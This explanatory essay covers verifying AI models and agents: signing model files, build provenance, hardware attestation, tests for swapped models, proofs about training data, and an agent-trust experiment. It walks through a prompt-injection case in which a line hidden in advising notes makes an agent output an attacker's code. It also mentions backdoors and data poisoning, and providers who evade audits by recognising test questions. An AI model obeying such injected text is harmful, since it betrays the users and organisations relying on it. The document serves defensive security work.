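A website can learn from a signed request which company's agent is calling, but not which model the agent runs or whether somebody has tampered with that model. Inspecting the model may miss a backdoor that a dishonest trainer has hidden in the weights, and even a trusted lab's staff can make mistakes or lose control of their accounts. Another approach is to check the pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code or training data into a released package or model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues that the people who use a model can't see into it, so its producer should make signed claims about it.

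Suppose a small lab trains a model called Heron to summarise medical notes, and a hospital wants to use it. The hospital would like to know whether the files it has are the ones the lab released. If a cloud company runs Heron for the hospital, the hospital would also like to know that the company hasn't replaced Heron with a cheaper model.

### Signing the files

Heron is a folder of files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. All of them matter, because an attacker can change how the model behaves by altering the tokenizer and leaving the weights alone. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing such folders, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. For Heron it would work like this:

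1. The lab's software hashes every file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its hash.
2. The software signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The lab uploads the model and the signature to a model hub, a website where people share models.
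4. The hospital downloads both, hashes the files again and checks the signature before loading anything.

An attacker who changes one weight would also have to correct the manifest, and then the signature would no longer fit.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since signing, but it doesn't show that the training data were clean. If somebody poisoned Heron's training data, or swapped the weights an hour before the lab signed them, the hospital's check would still succeed. Google (2025) wants to extend signing to datasets, but a signed dataset can still contain poisoned data.

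Signing early therefore helps. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that training software should sign a model automatically when it saves the weights. It also suggests that hubs could sign unsigned models as they arrive. A hub's signature would protect Heron from later tampering on the hub, but it wouldn't show that the upload matched what the lab had trained. OpenSSF points out that open hubs generally don't show this either.

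### Sigstore and its public log

With ordinary signing, the lab has to guard a private key for years, and the hospital has to find the right public key. The OpenSSF standard allows this, but it also works with Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't need a long-lived key:

1. The lab's release software logs in to an identity provider and receives a token that identifies it.
2. The software makes a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
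3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to the lab's identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The signature goes into a public log called Rekor, which returns a proof that the entry is there.

A thief who breaks into the lab next month will find no signing key to steal. The certificate has since expired, but the hospital can use the recorded signing time to confirm that the lab signed while the certificate was valid.

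The log is hard to rewrite unnoticed because every entry affects a single final hash, the root. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains. With eight entries, proving that Heron's is the third takes three hashes: those of the fourth entry, the first pair, and the last four entries. The hospital combines these with the hash of Heron's entry and should get the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs only about 30. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change.

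Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, accepts that Sigstore relies on a central log but doesn't consider this a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses check it. The lab needs to watch the log too. If a thief gets into the lab's login account and signs a fake Heron, the log will show an entry under the lab's name, but that helps only if the lab notices it.

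The hospital also has to specify whose signature it expects, because an attacker could alter Heron and sign the altered version under a different identity. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* therefore names both an IBM identity and the IBM login service that must have confirmed it.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes on its own hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM began signing its Granite models starting with version 4.0, including the copies on Hugging Face, the best-known open hub. IBM still advertises signing for version 4.2 on its *Granite* page, although in its instructions it calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Google has built a prototype for its hub Kaggle that signs models at upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

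In these examples, publishers sign their models, but customers also need to verify the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's deployment software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums but leaves customers to check the signature themselves. The instructions also have customers download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could give a first-time customer a false certificate along with a false model. Customers who kept the certificate from an earlier download would be safer.

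### Build levels for software

The hospital also needs a program to run Heron, and a safe model is little use if that program sends patients' notes to a stranger. Here it can look at the program's provenance. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for how far a package's build record can be trusted. SLSA's *Build* specification defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
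|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of who built the package, how, and from what | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version | The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Someone who can influence the build can corrupt it |
| Build L3 | Builds can't affect one another, and build steps can't reach the signing key | Tampering during the build | The source code or the build instructions may be malicious |

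Level 2 is useful against impostors. Suppose the lab calls its program heron-server, and an attacker puts a package with the same name on a public registry, hoping the hospital's software will fetch the wrong one. The attacker can't produce a signed record that names the lab's source code, so a hospital that requires such a record will reject the impostor. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, offers provenance at this level.

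Level 3 deals with attackers who get inside the build system. Build services save time by keeping files from one job in a cache for later jobs. If an attacker can run code in a minor test job, they may be able to put an altered library in the cache, and the release job will then build it into heron-server. The record will correctly list the lab's source code and build service even though the package is malicious. The attackers who compromised TanStack's packages used this trick. At level 3, the build service must prevent one job from planting files for another.

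According to SLSA, users of a level 2 build have to trust every developer who can influence it, while users of a level 3 build have to trust the build platform. On GitHub, developers reach level 3 by calling a shared set of build instructions instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

Even a perfectly isolated build packages whatever source code it receives. SLSA's newer Source Track covers part of this gap by recording how a change got into the source, including whether anyone reviewed it. Independent rebuilders offer another check by building the same source on their own machines and, if the build is reproducible, comparing the result with the official package. This works well for heron-server but badly for Heron itself, because repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run, and small differences in how graphics chips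 do arithmetic can produce different weights.

### Trusted publishing

The lab still has to get heron-server from the build service to the registry. Projects have often stored an upload password in the build system, and anyone who copied it could publish packages until somebody changed it. Trusted publishing replaces the password with a short-lived token:

1. The lab tells the registry which workflow (a named set of automated steps in a particular repository) may publish heron-server.
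2. When the workflow runs, the code-hosting service gives it a signed token that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow shows the token to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature, the names and the expiry time, and accepts the package if they are all in order.

Uploading with an expiring token issued to a workflow protects the lab from a leaked password or a developer who types one into a fake login page. But the registry verifies only that the uploader holds a token issued to the right workflow, so malicious code running inside that workflow can copy the token and use it before it expires.

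### What secure hardware can report

The hospital can check the files itself if it runs Heron on its own computers. But if it sends its notes to a cloud provider, it never sees the files, and a signature on them doesn't prove that the provider loaded them.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three properties: the hardware encrypts the memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, detects tampering, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A measurement here is simply a hash. To check for Heron, the hospital could proceed as follows:

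1. The hospital sends the provider a random number.
2. The provider's processor has already hashed the software in the protected area when it started.
3. That software includes the program that runs Heron, which hashes the weights as it loads them.
4. The processor signs a report containing both hashes and the random number. The graphics chip signs a report on its own configuration.
5. The hospital checks the signatures using the manufacturers' public keys, then compares the hashes with published values, including those in the lab's signed manifest.

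If the provider has loaded a cheaper model, the hash of the weights will be wrong. If it has changed the program to always report Heron's hash, the hash of the program will be wrong. If it sends yesterday's report, the random number will be wrong. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the customer can believe the weights' hash only after checking the code that computed it, so that code has to be open to inspection.

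The provider could still run Heron on one machine for the test and send the hospital's notes to another. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes that the hardware sign a statement linking each answer to the model, the input and the instructions the model received. The hospital can then check that Heron wrote a given summary, though the summary may still contain mistakes.

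The hospital now has to trust some new things, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists as the chip maker, the firmware and the service that verifies the reports. Physical access is another weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chip designers have accepted less protection against physical attack in return for speed. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets by fitting a device between a machine and its memory, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) recommends guarded data centres. Guards do little if the company under suspicion owns the building, though they help when a small company rents machines from a large cloud operator.

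The protection used to slow models considerably, but the slowdown can now be small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, compared the same eight-chip machine with protection on and off. Well-configured models lost 1 to 3 per cent of their output speed, while those running on standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from encrypting each instruction to the graphics chip separately. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection on, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the instructions together. Training lost 10 to 13 per cent of its speed because the chips exchange far more data.

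Those tests left out attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed a complete attestation at about 1.2 seconds. Hashing the weights can take much longer, but a provider can do it once at startup and reuse the result.

So cost is no longer a good reason for large providers to refuse attestation. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers who send prompts to a model verify it this way, although both companies sell secure hardware for other uses.

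### Detecting a swapped model from outside

Model substitution means secretly serving a different model from the one the customer is paying for, usually because it is cheaper to run. Without a hardware report, a hospital that pays for a model can only check for substitution by studying the model's answers.

There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers swap models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and found that researchers had used them in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer a named model) from three of the services. Eleven failed a test of whether their answers matched the named model's style, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5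 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A mismatch in style suggests that a reseller has swapped the model but doesn't prove it, and these results don't show how often official providers or large cloud companies swap models.

Subtle swaps are harder to spot. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models from compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Classifiers that read the answers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or use the substitute for only some requests.

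*API-TAIL* (2026) does better by measuring how surprising each answer is to the model that supposedly wrote it. The auditor runs a genuine copy of that model and looks up the probability it gives to each token in the provider's answer. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens score high. For a whole answer, the test computes

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(total variance)

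Suppose Heron's copy gives an expected total of 120 for an answer, with a variance of 100, and the actual total is 155. Then *z* is (155 − 120) ÷ √100 = 3.5. The test counts answers that score above 3. If honest scores followed a bell curve exactly, only about one in 740 would be above 3.

Honest providers use different settings, which can also make answers more surprising. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. So the test first finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero on average. It then compares the number of remaining odd answers with a threshold based on genuine answers under 16 to 19 plausible settings.

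An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But in one set-up, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test never detected it at 10 per cent of requests, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time at 25 per cent of requests.

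Agents need a different test because they often return an action instead of prose. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in a series of test situations and records which tools it chooses. It detected when one model was substituted for the other in all 630 pairs it evaluated.

These tests are worth running now because they need no help from the provider. However, *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model. A provider can also switch models after passing a test. A hardware report for each answer would deal with both problems, if the provider offered one.

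### Attesting test scores and training data

The hospital can have proof that it is getting Heron without knowing how good Heron is or what the lab trained it on. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses secure hardware to sign statements about both. For a test score, the hardware hashes the model, the questions and the result, and signs the hashes together.

This can work even if the lab keeps the weights secret. *Attestable Audit* describes an auditor's program that runs a benchmark inside secure hardware and publishes the score with the hash of the weights. If the hospital's provider later reports the same hash, the hospital knows the score belongs to the model it is using. The score could still mislead if the lab had trained Heron on the test questions.

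Training data are harder to check because training usually reads records from a disk in random order. The machine's operator could change a record after the first check, so the hardware has to hash each one as it arrives, but an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each record into a number, multiply the numbers together and keep the remainder after division by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. With toy values of 3, 5 and 7 and the prime 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. If somebody replaces the 5 with a 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so an operator can't secretly supply one record in place of another.

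Attestation added a modest amount of time when the software read data from disk. The times without attestation already include the overhead of running inside secure hardware.

| Task | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Adapt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to new data | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Run that Llama model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

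Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, get similar evidence without secure hardware. A program running beside the training software records a hash of each batch of data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. It then repeats a random sample of updates to see whether the declared data really produce the recorded change. If each update has a probability *p* of being repeated, and the lab cheats on *k* of them, the chance that every false update avoids the sample is

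(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1 per cent, a lab that cheats on 100 updates has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the sample, and one that cheats on 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. A lab that cheats on a single update would nearly always avoid it. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, but the experiments spread the data evenly through training.

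At 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. That overhead is small enough for academic work, though nobody has shown that the method works on models hundreds of times larger. The method also assumes that the lab can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the lab's own machines and is protected by scrambled code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, but a determined lab would have a strong incentive to break that protection.

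Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both the special chips and the scrambled code. They let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, a developer commits to a set of weights and proves how well they perform on given text, while the weights stay private. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of proof from one that covers every step of training. A proof about the finished model takes the same amount of computation however long the training took, but it doesn't show which data the lab used.

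Proving every training step would show that the lab used the data it declared, but it is still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and Heron might have a thousand times as many. Even a complete proof would not show that the data were safe. If they included a poisoned web page, the proof would be valid although Heron had learned from the page.

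## What a credential predicts about behaviour

Vouches, identity checks, signed requests and proofs of training each establish a fact about a source, but anyone relying on them still has to guess how the source will behave. The accuracy of that guess depends on who else holds the credential.

A credential is informative to the degree that good actors hold it more often than bad ones. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio:

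likelihood ratio = P(credential | good) ÷ P(credential | bad)

Here P(credential | good) is the probability that a good source holds the credential, and P(credential | bad) is the same probability for a bad source. Multiplying by the ratio gives the odds for a source that has passed the check:

odds that a holder is good = odds that any source is good × likelihood ratio

The earlier estimate of defenders per attacker among verified users was an application of this rule.

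### A gate and its imitators

In an invented example, a project receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are good. Its gate admits 80 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the rest, so 80 good and 45 bad submissions get through. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the odds that a submission is good rise from 1:9 before the gate to 16:9 for an admitted submission. At 30 minutes per review, the maintainers save 437.5 hours by not reviewing the 875 rejected submissions, but they lose 20 good ones.

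Now suppose bad contributors learn what the gate looks for. They buy old accounts, or have a language model write their introductions.

| Share of bad submissions admitted | Likelihood ratio | Submissions to review | Share that are good | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 1,000 | 10% | 500 hours |
| 5% | 16 | 125 | 64% | 62.5 hours |
| 40% | 2 | 440 | 18% | 220 hours |
| 80% | 1 | 800 | 10% | 400 hours |

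In the last row, the gate does no better than discarding a fifth of the submissions at random. The gate rejects the 20 good submissions in every row that has one, so imitation removes its benefit without reducing that loss.

The ratio also depends on what counts as bad. A maintainer's vouch might have a ratio of 16 for separating careful contributors from people who send unread AI output. But a patient saboteur could earn a vouch about as easily as an honest newcomer, so the same vouch could have a ratio close to 1 for sabotage.

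### Certificates on phishing sites

Website certificates are an example of how imitation can affect a real credential. A site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, presents a certificate linking its public key to its domain name. Browsers used to mark such sites with a padlock, which many people took to mean that the site was safe.

Most phishing sites, which imitate companies to collect passwords, at first lacked the HTTPS padlock. The industry association APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018) found that almost a quarter of 54,631 phishing sites used HTTPS, up from less than 3 per cent a year earlier. Part of the rise came from the general spread of encryption. But among the HTTPS phishing sites that imitated two popular brands, nearly three-quarters were on domains that phishers had registered themselves. One phisher bought a domain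 on 31 January 2018 and immediately used it for a fake PayPal page, with a free certificate from the automated issuer Let's Encrypt.

APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records* reports that the share of phishing sites with a padlock had reached 84 per cent by the end of 2020, compared with 66.8 per cent of all websites. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.668 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.8, so on these figures a padlock was weak evidence that a site was bad. The figures compare active phishing sites with all websites, including neglected ones.

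Honest sites have since caught up in their use of certificates. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) collected certificate data in 95.4 per cent of its scans of phishing sites and 98.6 per cent of its scans of apparently harmless ones. The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 1.03, so a certificate is almost no evidence that a site is honest. Google announced that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon (HKCERT, *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*). In Google's research, which Search Engine Journal quotes, only 11 per cent of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant.

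The certificates on phishing sites did what their issuers promised. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) reports that 94.5 per cent of them were of the weakest kind, for which the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It also lists 11 phishing sites with Extended Validation certificates, which require a check of the organisation behind the site. All 11 were legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. The stricter check seems to have kept impostors out, but it couldn't stop attackers from taking over a site that had already passed.

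A domain's age now predicts whether a site is phishing much better than its certificate does. Çolhak and colleagues found that 91.5 per cent of the harmless domains were more than five years old, while 21 per cent of the phishing domains had existed for a week or less. When they compared pages of similar simplicity, age separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with about 0.73 for the presence of a DNS record for receiving email. A phisher could add a mail record in minutes if browsers started to favour domains that have one, but to get an old domain they would have to buy one, break into one or wait for a new one to age.

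These figures probably overstate how well domain age predicts harm, because the harmless sites came from a list of the ten million highest-ranked domains. The choice of harmless sites also affects results for certificates. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found certificates for 88.1 per cent of popular .dk domains, 42.6 per cent of little-visited ones and 35.4 per cent of phishing domains. (The database searched was incomplete, which may explain why all three numbers are low.) Having a certificate on record therefore gives a ratio of 2.5 when the harmless sites are popular, but only 1.2 when they are little-visited. A gate usually has to judge little-visited sources, so a ratio measured on popular ones will overstate how well the gate works.

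Several weak signals can still be useful together. If two signals are independent both among good sources and among bad ones, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two ratios of 3 combine to give 9. But signals often overlap. For example, people with old accounts usually also have long records of contributions, so multiplying the ratios for those two signals would count much of the same evidence twice.

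### Malware with valid signatures

To get a code-signing certificate, a software publisher has to prove its identity to a certificate authority, which is a stricter check than most website owners have to pass. Windows shows the publisher's name when a signed program asks for extra privileges, and some anti-virus products skip signed files.

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) searched anti-virus records for malicious programs that carried signatures. It counted a program as malware only if at least 20 anti-virus products flagged it, which left 325 samples. Of these, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. Attackers had probably stolen the keys to 72 of the certificates. Issuers had granted another 27 to impostors or shell companies, including one in the name of a Korean delivery firm with no apparent connection to software.

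Only about one in 67 of the files that the anti-virus software detected as malware carried a signature of any kind, so a signature could still have been good evidence that a program was harmless if most harmless programs had one. But some anti-virus products didn't check signatures properly. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate files onto known ransomware. The signatures didn't match their new files, yet 34 products each missed at least one sample that they had caught unsigned.

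Attackers have since made more use of genuine certificates. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware and other unwanted programs. Most of the outright malware had signatures that didn't match, but 228,206 malware files carried certificates from publicly trusted issuers. Abuse of such certificates was four times as common in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years. The collection contains only signed files, so it can't show whether the share of all malware with a valid signature has grown.

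The same type of certificate was better evidence from some issuers than from others. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign accounted for a much larger share of the abused certificates than of those on harmless software, while Microsoft accounted for a smaller share. Zhao and colleagues found no significant link between a certificate's price and the amount of abuse, so a relying party can't use price to judge how carefully an issuer checks.

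Attackers also reuse an identity that has worked by applying again under a slightly different company name, for instance changing "LLC" to its Russian equivalent or replacing a capital I with a small l. In one case, Sectigo revoked two certificates that had signed malware, and the same attacker then got 16 more from the company. *Issued for Abuse*, a 2018 study of the underground trade in these certificates, explains that outsiders struggle to notice because no official list of legitimate software publishers exists and nobody can find compromised certificates by scanning the internet.

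A good record doesn't guarantee good behaviour. One certificate from 2016 was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it was used to sign malware, including a sample linked to a state-backed hacking group. The owners of most stolen certificates kept using them to sign harmless programs after the theft, so the signature alone couldn't show whether a program came from the owner or the thief.

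Issuers had revoked only 27 of Kim and colleagues' 111 certificates (24 per cent) and 17.56 per cent of those that signed malware in the newer collection. A trusted timestamp can keep a signature valid after its certificate expires, and 91,346 of the malware files still passed Windows' signature check when Zhao and colleagues tested them. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) showed that revoking a certificate does not invalidate the malware's signature if the issuer sets the revocation date too late, because signatures made before that date still count.

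### Testing credentials on AI agents

AI agents add another difficulty, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it reads while working. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (November 2026) tested the limits of checks on an agent's identity and configuration. They simulated eight organisations, each with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and a liaison agent to deal with outsiders. They used two of the organisations in their attacks.

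They added the checks one layer at a time:

| Layer added | What it checks | Attacks stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the model may still refuse | 43% |
| Identity | The requester signed the request with its own key | 49% |
| Trust | A recognised organisation certified that key, and the certificate is current and not revoked | 61% |
| Attestation | The agent runs its approved model, search tool and standing instructions | 76% |
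| Policy | Each database read or write follows fixed rules | 84% |

A fifth layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain ran 14 attacks on five models. They planned 75 trials per attack, with five wordings and three repetitions of each wording on each model. Five AI models decided by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | No checks | All checks | Layer that helped |
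|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| Issuer certifies another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Replaced model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Poisoned search tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
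| Altered standing instructions | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Repeat of a transaction already processed | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Agent told to take another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Insider asks for a bulk export | 96% | 81% | None |
| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% | None |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None; the log flags it |

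Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise when no check explains them. These swings include the apparent improvement against data theft and the apparent decline against the insider.

The most dramatic result, for the replaced model, is less surprising than it looks because the substitute was an ordinary model that did its job. The other agents had nothing to refuse, and only a comparison with the approved model could expose the substitute. For the compromised partner, the trust layer raised the share of attacks stopped from 37 to 93 per cent by refusing a partner that somebody had already revoked. (In most of the remaining 7 per cent, no judge returned a verdict.) The experiment therefore shows that agents can enforce a revocation, but not that anyone would discover the break-in in time to issue one.

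The average of 84 per cent combines two groups of attacks with very different results. In eight of the attacks, the attacker had a missing, false or withdrawn credential, or had altered an agent's configuration. For these eight, the first three layers raised the average share stopped from 43 to 100 per cent. In the other six, the requests could pass every identity and configuration check, and the same three layers raised the average only from 42 to 43 per cent. The policy layer then raised it to 63 per cent by restricting what the agents could do.

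The overall figure also gives each attack equal weight. If half of real attacks used hidden instructions and the rest were spread evenly over the other 13 types, the full system would stop about 69 per cent of all attacks.

The policy rules bar an agent from writing to another organisation's records on an outsider's orders, processing the same transaction twice or exporting sensitive records in bulk. A rule applies only when the agent makes the call it covers, and some models left out the transaction number that the software needed to spot a repeat. The checks didn't noticeably hinder ordinary work. Agents completed 91 per cent of harmless tasks without them and 92 per cent with them, and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request.

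The tests were simulated in a single program, so no signature crossed a real network. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The judges agreed on 96 per cent of their votes, which is reassuring only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only two of the five set-ups and inferred the rest. Without those three attacks, the average rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The attestation check also relies on reports from the machine that hosts the agent, which a dishonest operator could falsify.

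These limits make the exact percentages unreliable forecasts for real organisations. The difference between the two groups of attacks is more believable because it follows from what the checks examine.

### Genuine agents that read the wrong thing

Instructions hidden in data are the clearest case of a genuine agent going wrong. Nguyen and Husain put a line in a student's advising notes that told the agent to output a code chosen by the attacker. Such an attack could proceed like this:

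1. An adviser asks the university's agent to summarise the notes. The request has a valid signature, and the agent is running its approved model and instructions.
2. The agent fetches the notes, including the attacker's line.
3. The agent's software puts the university's instructions, the adviser's request and the notes into one sequence of tokens, which the model processes together.
4. Training has made the model more likely to follow its operator than a document, but this is only a tendency. The model may treat the attacker's line as part of its task and output the code.
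5. The agent returns the answer under its own name, and the log correctly records which agent and model were involved.

Every check gives a correct result. The agent holds the same certificate whether the notes are clean or poisoned, so the certificate's likelihood ratio for this attack is exactly 1. Attestation doesn't help, because it compares the agent's standing instructions with an approved copy, and nobody can approve in advance every document the agent will read.

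In the experiment, behaviour depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it in 93 per cent of trials. Knowing which model an agent runs is therefore useful to a relying party, provided somebody has tested that model against similar attacks. Even then, attackers who adapt can do much better than a fixed test suggests, as they did against the published defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

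Honest programmers have been misled in much the same way. Malware called Induc infected the tools that developers used to compile Delphi programs. The developers then built, signed and released infected software without knowing it. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which were used to compile Delphi programs. The signatures correctly identified the developers, who meant no harm.

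Limits on actions can contain some of the damage. If the hidden instruction had been to change another organisation's records, the policy layer would have blocked the change. But the attacker only wanted a code in the agent's answer, and the agent had permission to write answers. Combining private data from two offices is just as hard to block, because a legitimate request can require the same steps. Nguyen and Husain's system blocks neither attack. Its log flags the combined data for a person to review, but not the hidden instruction.

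## Who is shut out, and at what cost

A gate that keeps out bad sources also turns away some good ones. In the earlier invented example, the gate rejected 20 good submissions.

### The case for open entry

A good track record is the most useful evidence a stranger can offer, but newcomers don't have one. They could build one by getting work accepted, but they can't do that if they need a record before anyone will consider their work.

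Projects also recruit maintainers from the people they would be rejecting. Nearly every maintainer who didn't start the project was once a stranger to it, and their first patch was often clumsy and much like those of people who never came back.

Outsiders also notice things that insiders have stopped seeing. Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), an essay from a company that makes AI coding tools, describes someone who reported crashes in the terminal program Ghostty without knowing its programming language or much about terminals. The person used AI to write a script that decoded the crash files and looked for causes in the code. They then went to the project's chat server, admitted what they didn't know and asked whether the team wanted the reports. Mitchell Hashimoto read one, was impressed and asked for the rest, which led to fixes for four real crashes. A rule that admitted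 only people with a record would have excluded these reports, but one that required an introduction, like Vouch's, would probably have let this person in.

Steve Ruiz, who automatically closes all outside pull requests to his drawing tool, tldraw, takes the opposite view. Continue quotes his argument that once code is easy to write and bad work looks like good work, the value of outside contributions is "probably less than zero". Whether he is right depends on how much time good submissions save, how long reviews take and how many submissions are good. Suppose a good fix saves the maintainers four hours and every review takes half an hour. If 40 per cent of submissions are good, reviewing one gains 0.4 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.1 hours on average. If 10 per cent are good, it loses 0.1 hours.

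But that calculation leaves out recruits. Suppose one in 200 people who send a good fix becomes a maintainer and gives the project 500 hours. That adds 2.5 hours to the value of each good fix, so reviewing a submission gains an average of 0.1 × 6.5 − 0.5 = 0.15 hours, even when only 10 per cent are good. These numbers are invented, and the recruits' 500 hours arrive years later, while the current maintainers need the time this week. Closing the project to new contributors can therefore be reasonable for the people running it now, even if it leaves nobody to take over.

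### Why cheap names make people distrust strangers

Some distrust of newcomers would remain even if maintainers had plenty of time. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. Their model is a game that strangers play in pairs, round after round. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and scores as follows:

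| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. If a tenth leave each time, a player lasts ten rounds on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

If players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain. Everyone trusts newcomers and cheats only those who broke the rules in the last round. A player who cheats anyone else gains one point now but loses more in the next round.

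If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, scoring 2 every time while honest players score 1. The remedy in the paper is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, so nobody wants to be a newcomer twice. With *α* for the share of players who leave each round and *q* for how often a veteran cheats a newcomer, the necessary dues follow in four steps:

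1. A veteran who breaks the rules gains 1 point now.
2. With probability 1 − *α* the veteran is still playing in the next round, and has to start again as a newcomer.
3. A newcomer's round is worth 1 − 2*q*(1 − *α*) on average, because being cheated by a veteran turns a score of 1 into −1. A veteran's round is worth 1 + *αq*, because cheating a newcomer turns a 1 into a 2.
4. The difference is *q*(2 − *α*), so breaking the rules doesn't pay if (1 − *α*) × *q*(2 − *α*) is at least 1.

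The lowest rate that works is therefore

*q* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

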